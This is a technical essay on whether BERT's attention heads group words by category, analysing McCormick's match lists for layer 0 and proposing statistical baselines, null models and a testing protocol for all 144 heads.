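| walk | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
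| walking | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| walked | | | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| jump | | | | 1 | 1 |
| jumping | | | | | 3 |

The list for "walk" shares eleven entries with the list for "jump" and none with the list for "walked". The second-largest overlap is six entries, between "walked" and "jumped". The governing verbs disappear from the past-tense lists, as English grammar would predict, because "let him walked" is ungrammatical. Both past-tense lists instead contain "if", "be" and an ellipsis. The list for "walked" also has "as" and "when", which can introduce a clause with a past-tense verb.

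The -ing forms fit less well. Walter (2024), in *Forget doing it or forget to do it?*, notes that verbs of perception such as "see" and "watch" are most often followed by an -ing form, as in "watched the children playing". The list for "walking" still includes "saw" and "watch" but no longer includes "make", "let" and "help", which don't take an -ing form in this way. The list for "jumping" has none of these five verbs, although "saw him jumping" is as natural as "saw him walking". Several other verbs that Wordsmyth names, including "hear" and "notice", are also missing from every list.

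These results don't show that the head specialises in motion verbs. "Walk" and "jump" seem to share a pattern, but "eat" or "think" might share it too, since "let him eat" and "let him think" have the same structure. The only verbs McCormick tested on this head were motion verbs. "Walk" and "walked" had no overlap, which suggests that the head responds to something other than motion.

The abstract nouns give the grammatical reading some further support. "Freedom" returns "offer", "grant", "give", "given", "demand" and "request", all verbs that can take "freedom" as their object. Both "freedom" and "justice" return "help", "make" and "force". But the rest of the list for "justice" consists of words such as "men", "film" and "game", and lacks expected verbs such as "seek" or "demand". The list for "democracy" has no such verbs. The closest thing to a match between abstract nouns is "power",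 which appears in the lists for "justice" and "democracy".

A link between a word and its governing verb could thus explain much of what appears for eight of the 22 words: "happy", "content", "sad", "miserable", "depressed", "walk", "jump" and "freedom". It explains little or nothing for the other 14.

### Layer 0, head 2: compounds instead of categories

At head 2, the lists for the five animals hardly overlap. "Dog" and "lion" share "voice", "lion" and "wolf" share the word piece "##tia", and no other pair shares anything. "Lion" shares two entries with "couch", "sea" and "cell", which is more than it shares with any of the other animals.

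The animal words do not match one another either. Of the 75 entries in their lists, only "hound", for "dog", and "pussy", for "cat", are clearly words for animals. Both name the same kind of animal as their input, and both form a familiar expression with it ("hound dog" and "pussycat"). No list contains a different kind of animal from its input.

In another respect, the behaviour for "dog" does carry over. Many of the readable matches form a compound or a set phrase when placed before the input word:

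- "dog": hot, watch, guard, guide
- "lion": sea, mountain
- "wolf": gray
- "table": round, water, writing, periodic
- "bed": truck, river, creek, stream, flower
- "drive": disk, disc, flash, wheel, gene
- "rights": human, film, naming, broadcasting

"Home run", "criminal justice" and "competition law" follow the same form. About 40 of the 375 entries at this head form a recognisable expression with their input word, and around 15 of the 25 input words have at least one such entry. The exact numbers depend on how familiar an expression has to be. Many of these entries are near the top of their lists, such as "round" and "water" for "table", and "disk" and "disc" for "drive".

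McCormick described this head as looking for a context word to settle the meaning of the input. The compound reading, also inferred from the lists, is narrower. It agrees with his description for words such as "bed", since a river bed and a flower bed are quite different things. It also treats the matches as collocates rather than category members.

His security group provides a useful check. "Guard" and "watch" both appear in the list for "dog". If the head simply linked words that tend to occur together, "dog" should also appear in their lists, but it appears in neither. "Guard" instead has "honor" and "honour", as in "honor guard", and the first two matches for "watch" are "wrist" and "night". Like "guard" and "watch" in the list for "dog", these matches are words that would come before the given word in a compound.

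This one-way behaviour is the best evidence for the compound reading, although "dog" could have narrowly missed the top fifteen in both cases. It doesn't show that the head detects word order, because the projection leaves out position, and "hot" would match "dog" equally well in "the dog was hot". The query-key matrix only has to score "dog" attending to "guard" higher than "guard" attending to "dog", which requires an antisymmetric part.

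Much of the listing doesn't fit the compound pattern. "Sent", "send", "sends", "success" and "unsuccessfully" don't form compounds with "dog". "Walk" returns "heath", "marsh", "snow", "grass" and "earth", which are mostly places to walk rather than first halves of compounds with "walk". The lists for "sofa", "elephant", "sprint", "detect" and "surveillance" consist almost entirely of word pieces, names and short fragments. Some obvious compounds are also missing, such as "white elephant" and "video surveillance".

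### Animals under "fly" and furniture under "chair"

The list for "fly" contains more animals than the lists for all five animal words combined. It includes "swan", "pigs", "fish", "crane" and "dragon". Swans and cranes fly, pigs appear in the saying "when pigs fly", and "dragon" is the first half of "dragonfly". These matches fit either sense of "fly", the insect or the verb, but collocation explains them better than a shared category does. If the head matched the insect with other animals, it should also match "dog" and "lion" with animals.

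"Law" returns "bird", "fish" and "dog", which neither reading explains. "Fish" also appears in the lists for "bed" and "run", so its presence is weak evidence about any one of these words. McCormick would have missed all of this if he had tested only his animal group. The lists for "fly" and "law" show that animal words can rank highly at head 2 for the wrong inputs.

The best same-category matches at this head are "bed" and "dresser", both in the list for "chair". Neither forms a common expression with "chair", so compounds don't explain them. But they are the only pieces of furniture among the 75 entries for the furniture group. Vehicles are more frequent, with ten entries across the lists for "couch", "chair" and "bed", including "truck", "car", "tanks" and "sedan". Some of these could come from compounds such as "truck bed" and "sedan chair", but "truck" and "car" in the list for "couch"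 could not.

In the comment for this group, McCormick asked whether "couch" maps to "physical items". In a sense it does, since trucks and tanks are physical items. But this is a much weaker result than a match with other furniture, and almost any list of concrete nouns could meet such a loosely worded expectation.

### Do words in one group get similar lists?

The lists for "dog", "cat" and "wolf" could resemble one another even without naming other animals, which would suggest a shared pattern. A rough check is to count the entries two lists share. For each head, the table compares the average count for two words in the same group with the average for one word in the group and one outside it. It treats the two sets of emotion words as one group, and the forms of "walk" and "jump" as another.

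| Head | Group | Two words in the group | One word inside, one outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 3 | Emotion words | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Layer 0, head 3 | Animals | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Layer 0, head 3 | Forms of "walk" and "jump" | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Layer 0, head 3 | Abstract nouns | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Furniture | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Animals | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Movement | 0.1 | 0.2 |
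| Layer 0, head 2 | Security | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Abstract nouns | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At head 2, group membership makes almost no difference. Over all five groups, there are 12 overlaps among 50 pairs of words from the same group (0.24 per pair) and 48 among 250 pairs from different groups (0.19 per pair). The slightly higher figure for furniture comes from five overlaps. Two of those are the fragments "em" and "org", the only entries that "couch" and "sofa" share, which is surprisingly few for near-synonyms. Either the head discards most of what the two words have in common, or fifteen entries are too few to show it.

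Overlaps are more frequent at head 3, partly because a few tokens recur across its lists. [MASK] appears in 15 of the 22 lists, and "una" and "paper" appear in ten each. These tokens may be hubs, which match many unrelated vectors, so the comparison with words outside the group matters more than the raw overlap.

Pairs of emotion words share about twice as many entries as pairs made up of an emotion word and one of the other twelve words. This is the strongest sign of a shared pattern for any category in the test. The forms of "make" account for only part of the overlap. "City", for instance, appears for five emotion words and for no other word in the test.

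All ten emotion words are adjectives, while the other twelve words are nouns and verbs. Head 3 appears to be sensitive to grammatical form, as "walk" and "walked" suggest, so the overlap could be common to adjectives in general, not specific to emotion words. Testing a few adjectives unrelated to emotion, such as "wooden" or "tall", would have helped to separate the two explanations. The overlap is also very uneven. "Happy" shares seven entries with "content", only one with "cheerful" and none with "discouraged", but it shares four with the noun "justice".

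The higher figures for the other groups come from a few pairs. "Walk" and "jump" share eleven entries, a third of all the overlaps in their group. Among the abstract nouns, "justice" and "freedom" share five entries, while "freedom" and "democracy" share none.

McCormick tried six words on both heads: "cat", "wolf", "walk", "justice", "freedom" and "democracy". For each word, the two heads' lists of matches have no entries in common. "Walk", for example, matches "help" and "let" at head 3, but "heath" and "marsh" at head 2. The two heads clearly transform the same embeddings differently, so there is some division of labour between them, but nothing in the lists suggests that it is by word category.

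### An emotion-related head that McCormick did not follow up

The scan found a more promising head for emotion words than either of the two McCormick followed up. One list from this head (layer 3, head 8) includes "emotional", "expression", "expressions", "emotion", "faces", "hearts", "mental" and "disorders". The input was apparently "happy", because McCormick presents this list beside the one for "happy" from layer 0, head 3.

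About half of the entries relate to emotion or its expression. The rest include "genesis", "aftermath", "concurrently" and "jasper". Strictly speaking, this list doesn't show a same-category match either, since it contains words about emotions but no other emotion, such as "sad" or "afraid". "Happy" might describe "faces" or an "expression". Still, if the head returned these words for "sad", "scared" and "hopeful", but not for "wooden" or "table", that would be good evidence of a shared pattern for emotion words.

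McCormick never ran the word groups on this head, though he would only have had to change the layer and head numbers in his code. The result would have needed more caution than those from layer 0, because a stored embedding is a poorer substitute for a head's actual input at layer 3. McCormick also found this list by skimming 192 of them for interesting examples, and searching that many makes it more likely that one will look appealing by chance.

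McCormick prints the lists for the two heads in his post, then moves on to GPT-2 without saying whether the animals, emotion words or abstract nouns behaved as a group. In the introduction to his *Patterns and Messages* series, he mentions finding heads that align with topics such as geography and religion, but he doesn't connect them to these BERT lists. In his longer follow-up on GPT-2, he warns of "a big risk" of jumping to false conclusions from lists of words.

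The post's closing discussion is more confident, suggesting that knowing which heads handle syntax and which handle meaning could guide the removal of heads or specialised training. McCormick attributes this discussion to o3-mini-high, an OpenAI language model. The discussion adds no further tests or other evidence of what the BERT heads do.

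## Baselines, chance and the parts of the attention score the test omits

To judge whether a match such as "bed" in the list for "chair" means anything, we need to know how closely the list follows the ranking BERT computes when it processes text, and how many category matches would appear in a head that doesn't specialise.

### The full score in the first layer

BERT changes a token's embedding before layer 0 receives it. Let x_i be the embedding of the token at position i, t_i the vector for that position, and g_i the segment vector, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second stretch of text. BERT adds the three:

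u_i = x_i + t_i + g_i

Layer normalisation then rescales the sum. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ_i, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β:

h_i = γ ⊙ (u_i − mean(u_i)) / σ_i + β

Here ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The head computes its query and key from these vectors and adds a bias of 64 learned numbers to each:

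score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i + b_Q) · (W_K h_j + b_K) / 8

The attention weight from token i to token j is exp(score(i, j)) divided by the sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all tokens k in the input.

The division by 8 stops the scores from growing with the size of the head. In a footnote, *Attention Is All You Need* illustrates the problem with queries and keys made of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With 64 such numbers, the dot product has a standard deviation of 8. Dividing doesn't change the order of the tokens, but the size of the final differences determines how much more attention one token gets than another, and a match list doesn't show that size. If "dog" gives "guard" a score 0.1 higher than it gives "cat", "guard" gets 11% more attention than "cat". If the difference is 3, it gets 20 times as much.

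If we ignore layer normalisation, the query and the key are each a sum of four parts, so multiplying them out gives 16 products.

| Part of the query | With x_j | With t_j | With g_j | With b_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding x_i | Kept by the test | Omitted | Cancels in a single passage | Cancels |
| Position t_i | Omitted | Omitted | Cancels in a single passage | Cancels |
| Segment g_i | Omitted | Omitted | Cancels in a single passage | Cancels |
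| Query bias b_Q | Omitted | Omitted | Cancels in a single passage | Cancels |

The test keeps only x_iᵀ M x_j, where M is the query-key matrix. The products with the key bias b_K add the same amount to all of a token's scores, so the softmax cancels them. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, conclude that one can always disable the key bias without consequence. The products with the segment vector g_j also cancel if the input is a single passage, because all its tokens share that vector. Eight products remain, and the test omits seven of them.

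The product of the query bias with x_j matters most for word categories. It doesn't depend on the attending word, so it can make a head favour certain tokens whatever the input. Suppose the kept product gives "guard" 3 and "cat" 2 when "dog" is attending, and the query bias adds 0 for "guard" and 2 for "cat". The match list would put "guard" first, but BERT would score "cat" higher.

Cordonnier and colleagues store this product as a single vector per head, W_Kᵀ b_Q. It has 768 numbers, so one could compare it with the vocabulary like a pattern vector. The resulting list would give direct evidence of a preference, which the word groups can't.

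The products that mix words with positions seem to matter less. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, expanded the first-layer score into four products: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. They plotted each one for a batch of sentences in a pre-trained BERT, and the two mixed products looked uniform. They then trained a model without the mixed products, which also used separate weights for positions and treated [CLS] differently. Its average score on a set of language tasks was 84.47, against 82.96 for the ordinary design. BERT evidently doesn't need the mixed products, although the other changes may also have affected the score.

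The product of position with position is harder to dismiss. A head may attend mainly to the previous token, and the projection would still return fifteen words for every input. Ke and colleagues point out that words and positions pass through the same query and key weights. Some of a head's 64 directions may therefore be used for positions, and the words that happen to align with them would look arbitrary. This might explain lists like the one for "sofa" at layer 0, head 2, which is mostly fragments.

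Layer normalisation complicates the split. Its shift β adds W_Q β to the query bias, so a head can favour some tokens even if b_Q is zero. Its gain scales coordinates by different amounts, which is equivalent to rescaling the rows and columns of M. The segment products no longer cancel exactly, because σ_j differs between tokens. Researchers often leave normalisation out anyway. The interpretability survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), for example, omits it from its equations for simplicity.

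### Cosine similarity and the length of embeddings

For any one pattern vector, cosine similarity and the dot product rank tokens differently only because embeddings differ in length. In BERT, rarer words tend to have longer embeddings. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, found a mean length of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for the rarest group they measured. With these mean lengths and a pattern vector of length one, a common word with a cosine of 0.20 would have a dot product of 0.19, while a rare word with a cosine of 0.15 would have 0.22. Ranking by raw dot product would fill the lists with rarer tokens. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, warn of the same bias in tables of scores for pairs of tokens.

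But BERT doesn't use the stored embeddings at their original lengths. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) notes that each layer normalisation fixes the length of BERT's vectors. McCormick's guess that the vectors need normalising is therefore reasonable, and cosine may be closer than the raw dot product to what BERT computes. Cosine isn't an exact match, because BERT normalises the sum of three vectors. A long embedding makes up more of that sum, so rare tokens keep some of their advantage.

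A more faithful version would add a typical position vector and the segment vector to every embedding, apply BERT's own normalisation and then take the dot product. McCormick's later work on GPT-2 came closer to this by applying each layer's input normalisation to every vocabulary embedding before comparing it with the pattern vectors.

None of this fully fixes the test above layer 0. By layer 3, where the scan found the emotion-related list, 36 heads and three feed-forward blocks have added their outputs to the vector for "happy", and six more normalisations have rescaled it. For layers above 0, one could run BERT on a large body of text and average each word's input vectors at a given layer, but this would lose the convenience of working from the weights alone.

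### Hubs

The tokens [MASK], "una" and "paper" look like hubs at layer 0, head 3. If the head's 330 entries were spread evenly over the vocabulary, the expected count for any one token would be about 0.01, yet each of these appears in at least ten of the 22 lists. Two words can share one of these matches without being related in meaning.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied hubs in five language models, not including BERT. They called an item a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of other items at least ten times as often as expected. One cause of hubs is that distances in a space with many dimensions tend to become nearly equal, so a point slightly closer to the average than the rest can be the nearest neighbour of many points while remaining far from all of them.

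When Nielsen and colleagues compared vocabulary items with one another by ordinary distance, the main hubs were mostly junk tokens, including the padding and mask symbols in one model. The hubs did not correlate with word frequency, so removing common words would not have removed them. The paper recommends correcting for hubs in any such comparison.

These hubs don't necessarily affect the model itself because, as Nielsen and colleagues note, a head compares a token only with the other tokens in its input. "Una" can rank highly for "puppy" in a search of 30,522 tokens, but that has no effect on attention in an English sentence about puppies that doesn't contain "una".

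[MASK] is a less clear case because it made up about 12% of the tokens in BERT's training input, so a head could have learned to attend to it. One could test this by passing random vectors through the head. If [MASK] still tops most of the lists, its position is weak evidence about how the head treats "puppy" or "sad".

Without the hubs [MASK], "una" and "paper", the small excess overlap among animals at this head disappears. Two animals then share an average of 0.3 entries, while an animal and another word share 0.4. Two emotion words still share an average of 2.1 entries, down from 3.5, while an emotion word and another word share 0.9, down from 1.7. Hubs therefore don't account for the overlap among emotion words. The remaining explanation is that all ten are adjectives.

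Deleting troublesome tokens can also remove meaningful results. In GPT-2, McCormick found that the closest matches to a vector were often all very frequent or all very rare tokens. He filtered the results using the model's built-in bias towards predicting frequent tokens and against predicting rare ones. If the total bias of a list passed a threshold, he replaced the whole list with the label "(high bias)". He acknowledged that some of these vectors probably do stand for words such as "the" and "and", and identified one table where the filter was probably wrong.

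The same frequency filter could seriously distort the results for BERT. At head 3, "walk" and "jump" match verbs such as "make" and "let", which are among the most common in English, so the filter might remove those matches.

A gentler correction subtracts each token's average similarity over all input words:

adjusted match(a, j) = cos(p_a, x_j) − average over w of cos(p_w, x_j)

This lowers [MASK] under "puppy" unless [MASK] matches "puppy" better than it matches most words. This would also hide a head's preference for animals, because such a head would give animals a high average. Reporting both versions makes sense.

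### What the embeddings already contain

A head whose query-key matrix is close to the identity returns each word's nearest neighbours in the stored embeddings, so it can pass every same-category matching test without specialising in anything. Layer 2, head 6, which matched "couch" with itself and "sofa", may be such a head. BERT's embeddings probably place the two words close together, but McCormick doesn't list the words' nearest neighbours in those embeddings.

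BERT's embeddings contain some categories before any attention head acts on them. *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* projects the embeddings of a case-sensitive BERT model onto two dimensions. Numbers form distinct clusters, and the tokens for recent years lie along a curve with "70s", "80s" and "90s" nearby. Names, locations and some word classes also seem to occupy separate areas.

The quantity to measure is therefore the gain over the embeddings. Take an animal a, another animal b and a token c that isn't an animal, all at random. Let A be the probability that b matches the pattern vector of a better than c does. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Let A₀ be the same probability when the embedding of a replaces its pattern vector. Then

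gain = A − A₀

If A is 0.93 and A₀ is 0.90, the head separates animals slightly better than the embeddings do. McCormick's function would produce the baseline lists if given the identity matrix instead of a head's matrix. The same comparison works for shared patterns if the head's score uses the pattern vectors of b and c instead of their embeddings.

A positive gain is a demanding standard, though, because a head reads only 64 dimensions and will usually lose some of what the embeddings contain. Suppose A falls from 0.90 to 0.85 for animals but by an average of 0.25 for twenty other categories. The head adds nothing to the grouping of animals, but it preserves that grouping unusually well. That is also distinctive treatment, and detecting it requires testing many categories on the same head.

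### How many matches chance produces

Suppose the vocabulary contains 100 animal tokens, and a list consists of fifteen tokens drawn at random from all 30,522. The chance that the list contains no animal is about (1 − 100/30,522)¹⁵, or 95.2%, so about 4.8% of random lists contain at least one. Feeding 100 words to the 12 heads of the first layer would produce 1,200 lists.

| Animals in the list | Chance for one random list | Expected among 1,200 lists |
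|---|---|---|
| At least one | 4.8% | 58 |
| At least two | 0.11% | 1.3 |
| At least three | 0.0015% | 0.02 |

Someone who skims 1,200 lists for animals will thus find dozens of examples by luck. A list with three animals looks much more impressive.

By the same calculation, the 45 entries for the three animal words at head 3 would contain 0.15 animals on average by chance, so a head that does not group animals would probably list none. Finding none therefore rules out only strong same-category matching, which would have put several animals in each list.

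But real lists don't behave like random draws, because similar tokens have similar embeddings. A pattern vector close to one animal will often be close to others. If animals always appeared in threes but the expected number per list stayed the same, about 20 of the 1,200 lists would contain at least three animals, roughly a thousand times as many as in the table.

The list for "puppy" at head 3 contains four three-digit numbers (266, 334, 336 and 338). *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* counts 258 three-digit tokens in the vocabulary it examines. If McCormick's version of BERT has about as many, a random list would contain four or more of them only once in about 160,000 tries. These odds don't show that the head associates puppies with three-digit numbers, because the tokens lie close together and the four matches amount to little more than one coincidence.

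The animals under "fly" at head 2 look just as unlikely to be there by chance. If "swan", "pigs", "fish" and "crane" are all among the 100 animal tokens, the chance of four or more animals in a random list is about one in seven million. We can reject random draws as an explanation, but this doesn't show that the head groups animals, since it hardly ever matches one animal with another.

### Random matrices as a stricter comparison

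A better null hypothesis keeps BERT's real embeddings, with all their clusters and hubs, and randomises only the head. Any query-key matrix can be written as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

Here U and V each have 64 perpendicular columns of length one, and Σ contains 64 non-negative singular values, which give the strength of each direction. A random counterpart keeps Σ but replaces U and V with random matrices of the same kind. This preserves the rank and the strengths but removes any learned information about which words go together. Testing the word groups on a thousand such matrices shows how many matches the embeddings produce without a trained head.

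The rank of a head's matrix and the spread of its singular values both matter. A rank-one matrix gives every word the same list or its reverse, and a matrix with one dominant singular value comes close to this. Its lists would overlap heavily for any group of words, so a null with evenly spread singular values would make such a head look specialised. Cordonnier and colleagues found that the matrices of single heads in BERT-base do not have especially low rank on average, but individual heads may differ.

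Cordonnier and colleagues also found that the heads of a layer overlap. About a third of the available dimensions capture almost all the strength of their combined query-key matrix. Trained heads therefore concentrate on certain parts of the space, unlike fully random matrices. A second null can account for this by keeping the 64-dimensional spaces that U and V span and randomly mixing the directions within each. The scrambled head still reads the same parts of the embeddings but no longer pairs them as the trained head does.

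Neither null replaces the embedding baseline. With U and V chosen independently, similar words are no more likely to match each other than dissimilar ones. Any real head that even slightly favors matches between similar words in general would therefore beat this null on nearly every category, including animals and furniture.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such comparisons. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard methods found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper repeats the exercise with a BERT model with entirely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal measurements correlated with whether a review was positive, but only without correcting for the number of measurements tried. A simple classifier trained on the random model's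 vectors also had better than trivial accuracy.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the harder cases are effects that look large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. Animals under "fly" could be such a case. As a related safeguard, Elhelo and Geva compared heads in later models with randomly initialised ones when choosing their 15% threshold for assigning a function to a head.

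### Choosing the words

Three animals form only three pairs, and five form ten. Thirty words would form 435, so a single pair such as "walk" and "jump" could no longer dominate the average. Each word would still have to be a single token in BERT's vocabulary, a restriction Elhelo and Geva also accept in their word lists.

The comparison words should match the category in frequency. Li and colleagues found that frequent words in BERT lie closer to their neighbours than rare ones. The mean distance to the three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group. A category of common words, such as words for family members, could therefore look more coherent than random tokens for reasons unrelated to meaning.

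Comparisons should also control for word form, since "walk" and "walked" give different results at head 3. One should compare singular nouns with other singular nouns, and emotion adjectives with other adjectives.

WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, can supply the categories, so the person reading the lists doesn't have to decide what counts as an animal. It also includes rare senses, so a sensible rule would be to accept a word only if its first listed sense belongs to the category.

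One should set aside half the words in each category before the search. If a search over 144 heads finds one that seems to group the first 50 animals, the other 50 provide a fair test. McCormick tried something similar with his word groups at head 2, but he chose the extra words himself and set no standard for success.

### Control tasks

Another check is to use random categories, a method researchers have developed most fully for probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors contain the property, or only that the probe has memorised the answer for each word.

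Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a meaningless task to measure how well a probe can do by memorising alone. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same probe to predict it. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

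On vectors from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, a simple linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed, but selectivity, the gap between the two accuracies, fell from 26.0 to 4.5 points.

The word-group test trains no classifier that could memorise the answers, but meaningless categories still provide a useful baseline. One would draw groups of tokens that resemble the animal words in frequency and word form but share no meaning, then measure the gain for each group. If many of these groups score as high as the animal words, the animal result isn't evidence of specialisation.

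One random group isn't enough, since its members may have something in common by accident. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection to control tasks. Its probing method reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which would suggest that the method is unselective, but other results in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the model's vectors. Drawing a thousand random groups reduces the effect of any one accidental similarity, but it doesn't establish that this assumption holds.

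The control should also preserve any irrelevant structure that could produce a high score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead a model to the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The probes still beat this control in all 50 cases in the main analysis. The equivalent for word categories is to shuffle words only within the same frequency band and grammatical form.

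### Readable patterns from random directions

A statistical test can show that a list is unusual, but a person still has to identify what the words have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how reliable these interpretations are. They collected 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels, and used the same uncased BERT-base model as McCormick.

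For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector at [CLS]. They chose single coordinates of this vector, which they called neurons, and listed the ten sentences with the highest value on each. They did the same for random directions in the space, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

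| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions were as easy to interpret as neurons. Any direction points to some region of the space, where neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. Similarly, a match list can contain related words because the pattern vector points towards a cluster of them, even if the head has no function that involves those words.

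The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. For one neuron, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia sentences described dated events, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

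A match list takes its fifteen tokens from the whole vocabulary, so it depends on which tokens are candidates but not on a choice of sentences. One could make separate lists from common words, rarer words and word pieces, and check whether the same interpretation fits all three.

Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported a pattern for 56% of the directions, while another reported more patterns than there were directions. Grammatical and category readings of McCormick's lists may also depend on the reader. A person determined to find compounds in the lists at head 2, for example, can find many. A simple check would be to shuffle the lists among the 25 input words and ask someone who doesn't know the true pairing to count expressions in both versions.

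### A protocol for all 144 heads

The following procedure combines these checks. It would give a clear answer about the weights of BERT-base, but finding out whether the heads behave accordingly would require tests on continuous text.

1. Before examining any head, take about twenty categories from WordNet, each with at least sixty single-token members if the vocabulary allows. Keep words with one main sense and the same grammatical form. Put half of each category aside.

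2. For every category, draw a thousand control groups of the same size, matched for frequency and grammatical form.

3. Prepare the vectors. For layer 0, add a typical position vector and the segment vector to each embedding and apply BERT's normalisation. For each later layer, run BERT on a large body of text and average the vectors with which each token enters that layer.

4. Compute the scores with the query bias included, so that a head's fixed preferences are visible. Repeat without the bias to see which results depend on the attending word. Leave out each input token's match with itself.

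5. For each head and category, measure same-category match and shared patterns as gains over the vectors from step 3. Compare each gain with those for the control groups and for the other categories. Use the query bias to test for preference, and the value-output matrix to test whether the head writes members of the category.

6. Scramble all 144 heads in both of the ways described above, a thousand times each. With twenty categories there are 2,880 combinations of head and category, of which 144 would pass a 5% test by luck. To allow for this, express every gain in standard deviations of its own null distribution and record the largest one in each round. A real head passes only if it exceeds 95% of these maxima.

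7. Repeat the measurement for the heads that pass, using the words set aside in step 1.

8. Only then read the match lists. Mix them with lists from scrambled heads, and have at least two people describe what they see without knowing which lists are real.

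## What BERT's heads do with word meaning in running text

McCormick's lists rank the whole vocabulary, but a head processing a sentence can attend only to the tokens in it. Other researchers have run text through BERT and measured this attention directly. Much of their work dates from 2019 and 2020, and most of it concerns grammar, though a few studies tested relations of meaning between two words, such as synonymy. The clearest evidence of word categories comes from the vectors that whole layers produce, not from single heads.

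### Heads that follow grammatical relations

In 2019, *What Does BERT Look at?* tested each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a parser, without further training. A head's prediction for each word was the other word that received the most attention, excluding [CLS] and [SEP]. The paper compared these predictions with the grammatical relations annotated in a collection of Wall Street Journal articles. Because many relations hold between neighbouring words, the baseline was a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

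| Relation | Example of the attention | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | "the" to "dog" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | "dog" to "walked" in "she walked the dog" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | "in" to "park" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | "dog" to "barked" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | "guard" to "dog" | 70.4% | 70.2% |

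The best single head found only 34.5% of all grammatical relations, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always chooses the next word. Individual heads specialise in particular relations, but these relations are not categories of meaning, so a head that links direct objects to their verbs may treat "dog" and "justice" alike.

The result for direct objects makes the grammatical reading of McCormick's layer 0, head 3 more plausible, since BERT evidently has heads that attend from a noun to its governing verb. However, none of the best heads is in the first three layers. The compound reading of layer 0, head 2 has less support, because *What Does BERT Look at?* tested attention in both directions and found no head that did much better at compounds than picking the neighbouring word. A head could still help with a few compounds, such as "hot dog". The paper's main results seem to come from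 the case-sensitive version of BERT, so its heads need not correspond to McCormick's.

The paper's one test of meaning was of coreference, in which expressions such as "the dog" and "it" refer to the same thing. One head attended most to a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention with the same main word worked 52% of the time, and a simple rule-based system worked 69% of the time. For mentions built on common nouns, the head was right 58% of the time, compared with 40% for picking the same main word. The paper suggests that the head may match synonyms, but supports this only with an example. Coreference also differs from category membership, since two different dogs in a story belong to the same category but don't corefer.

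Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) later set a stricter standard for assigning such roles in *The heads hypothesis*. They divided a head's average attention to the tokens it should favour by its average attention to all tokens in the passage, so a head that attends evenly scores 1. They found that a few passages with extreme scores could lift a head's average above the threshold for a role even when the head did not pass a significance test for it. They tested heads for attention to grammatically related words, nearby words, special tokens and words in the same sentence, but not to any category of meaning.

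### Attention to special tokens

In layers 6 to 10 (as numbered in *What Does BERT Look at?*), more than half of all attention goes to [SEP]. With two [SEP] tokens in a passage of about 128 tokens, evenly spread attention would give them only about one sixty-fourth of the total.

The paper proposes that heads attend to [SEP] as a way of doing nothing, since a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no word in the passage is relevant. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns attend mostly to [SEP]. The paper also measured how sensitive BERT's predictions are to small changes in each attention weight, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to [SEP] made little difference. [SEP] probably doesn't collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because [SEP] tokens give more than 90% of their own attention to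 themselves and each other.

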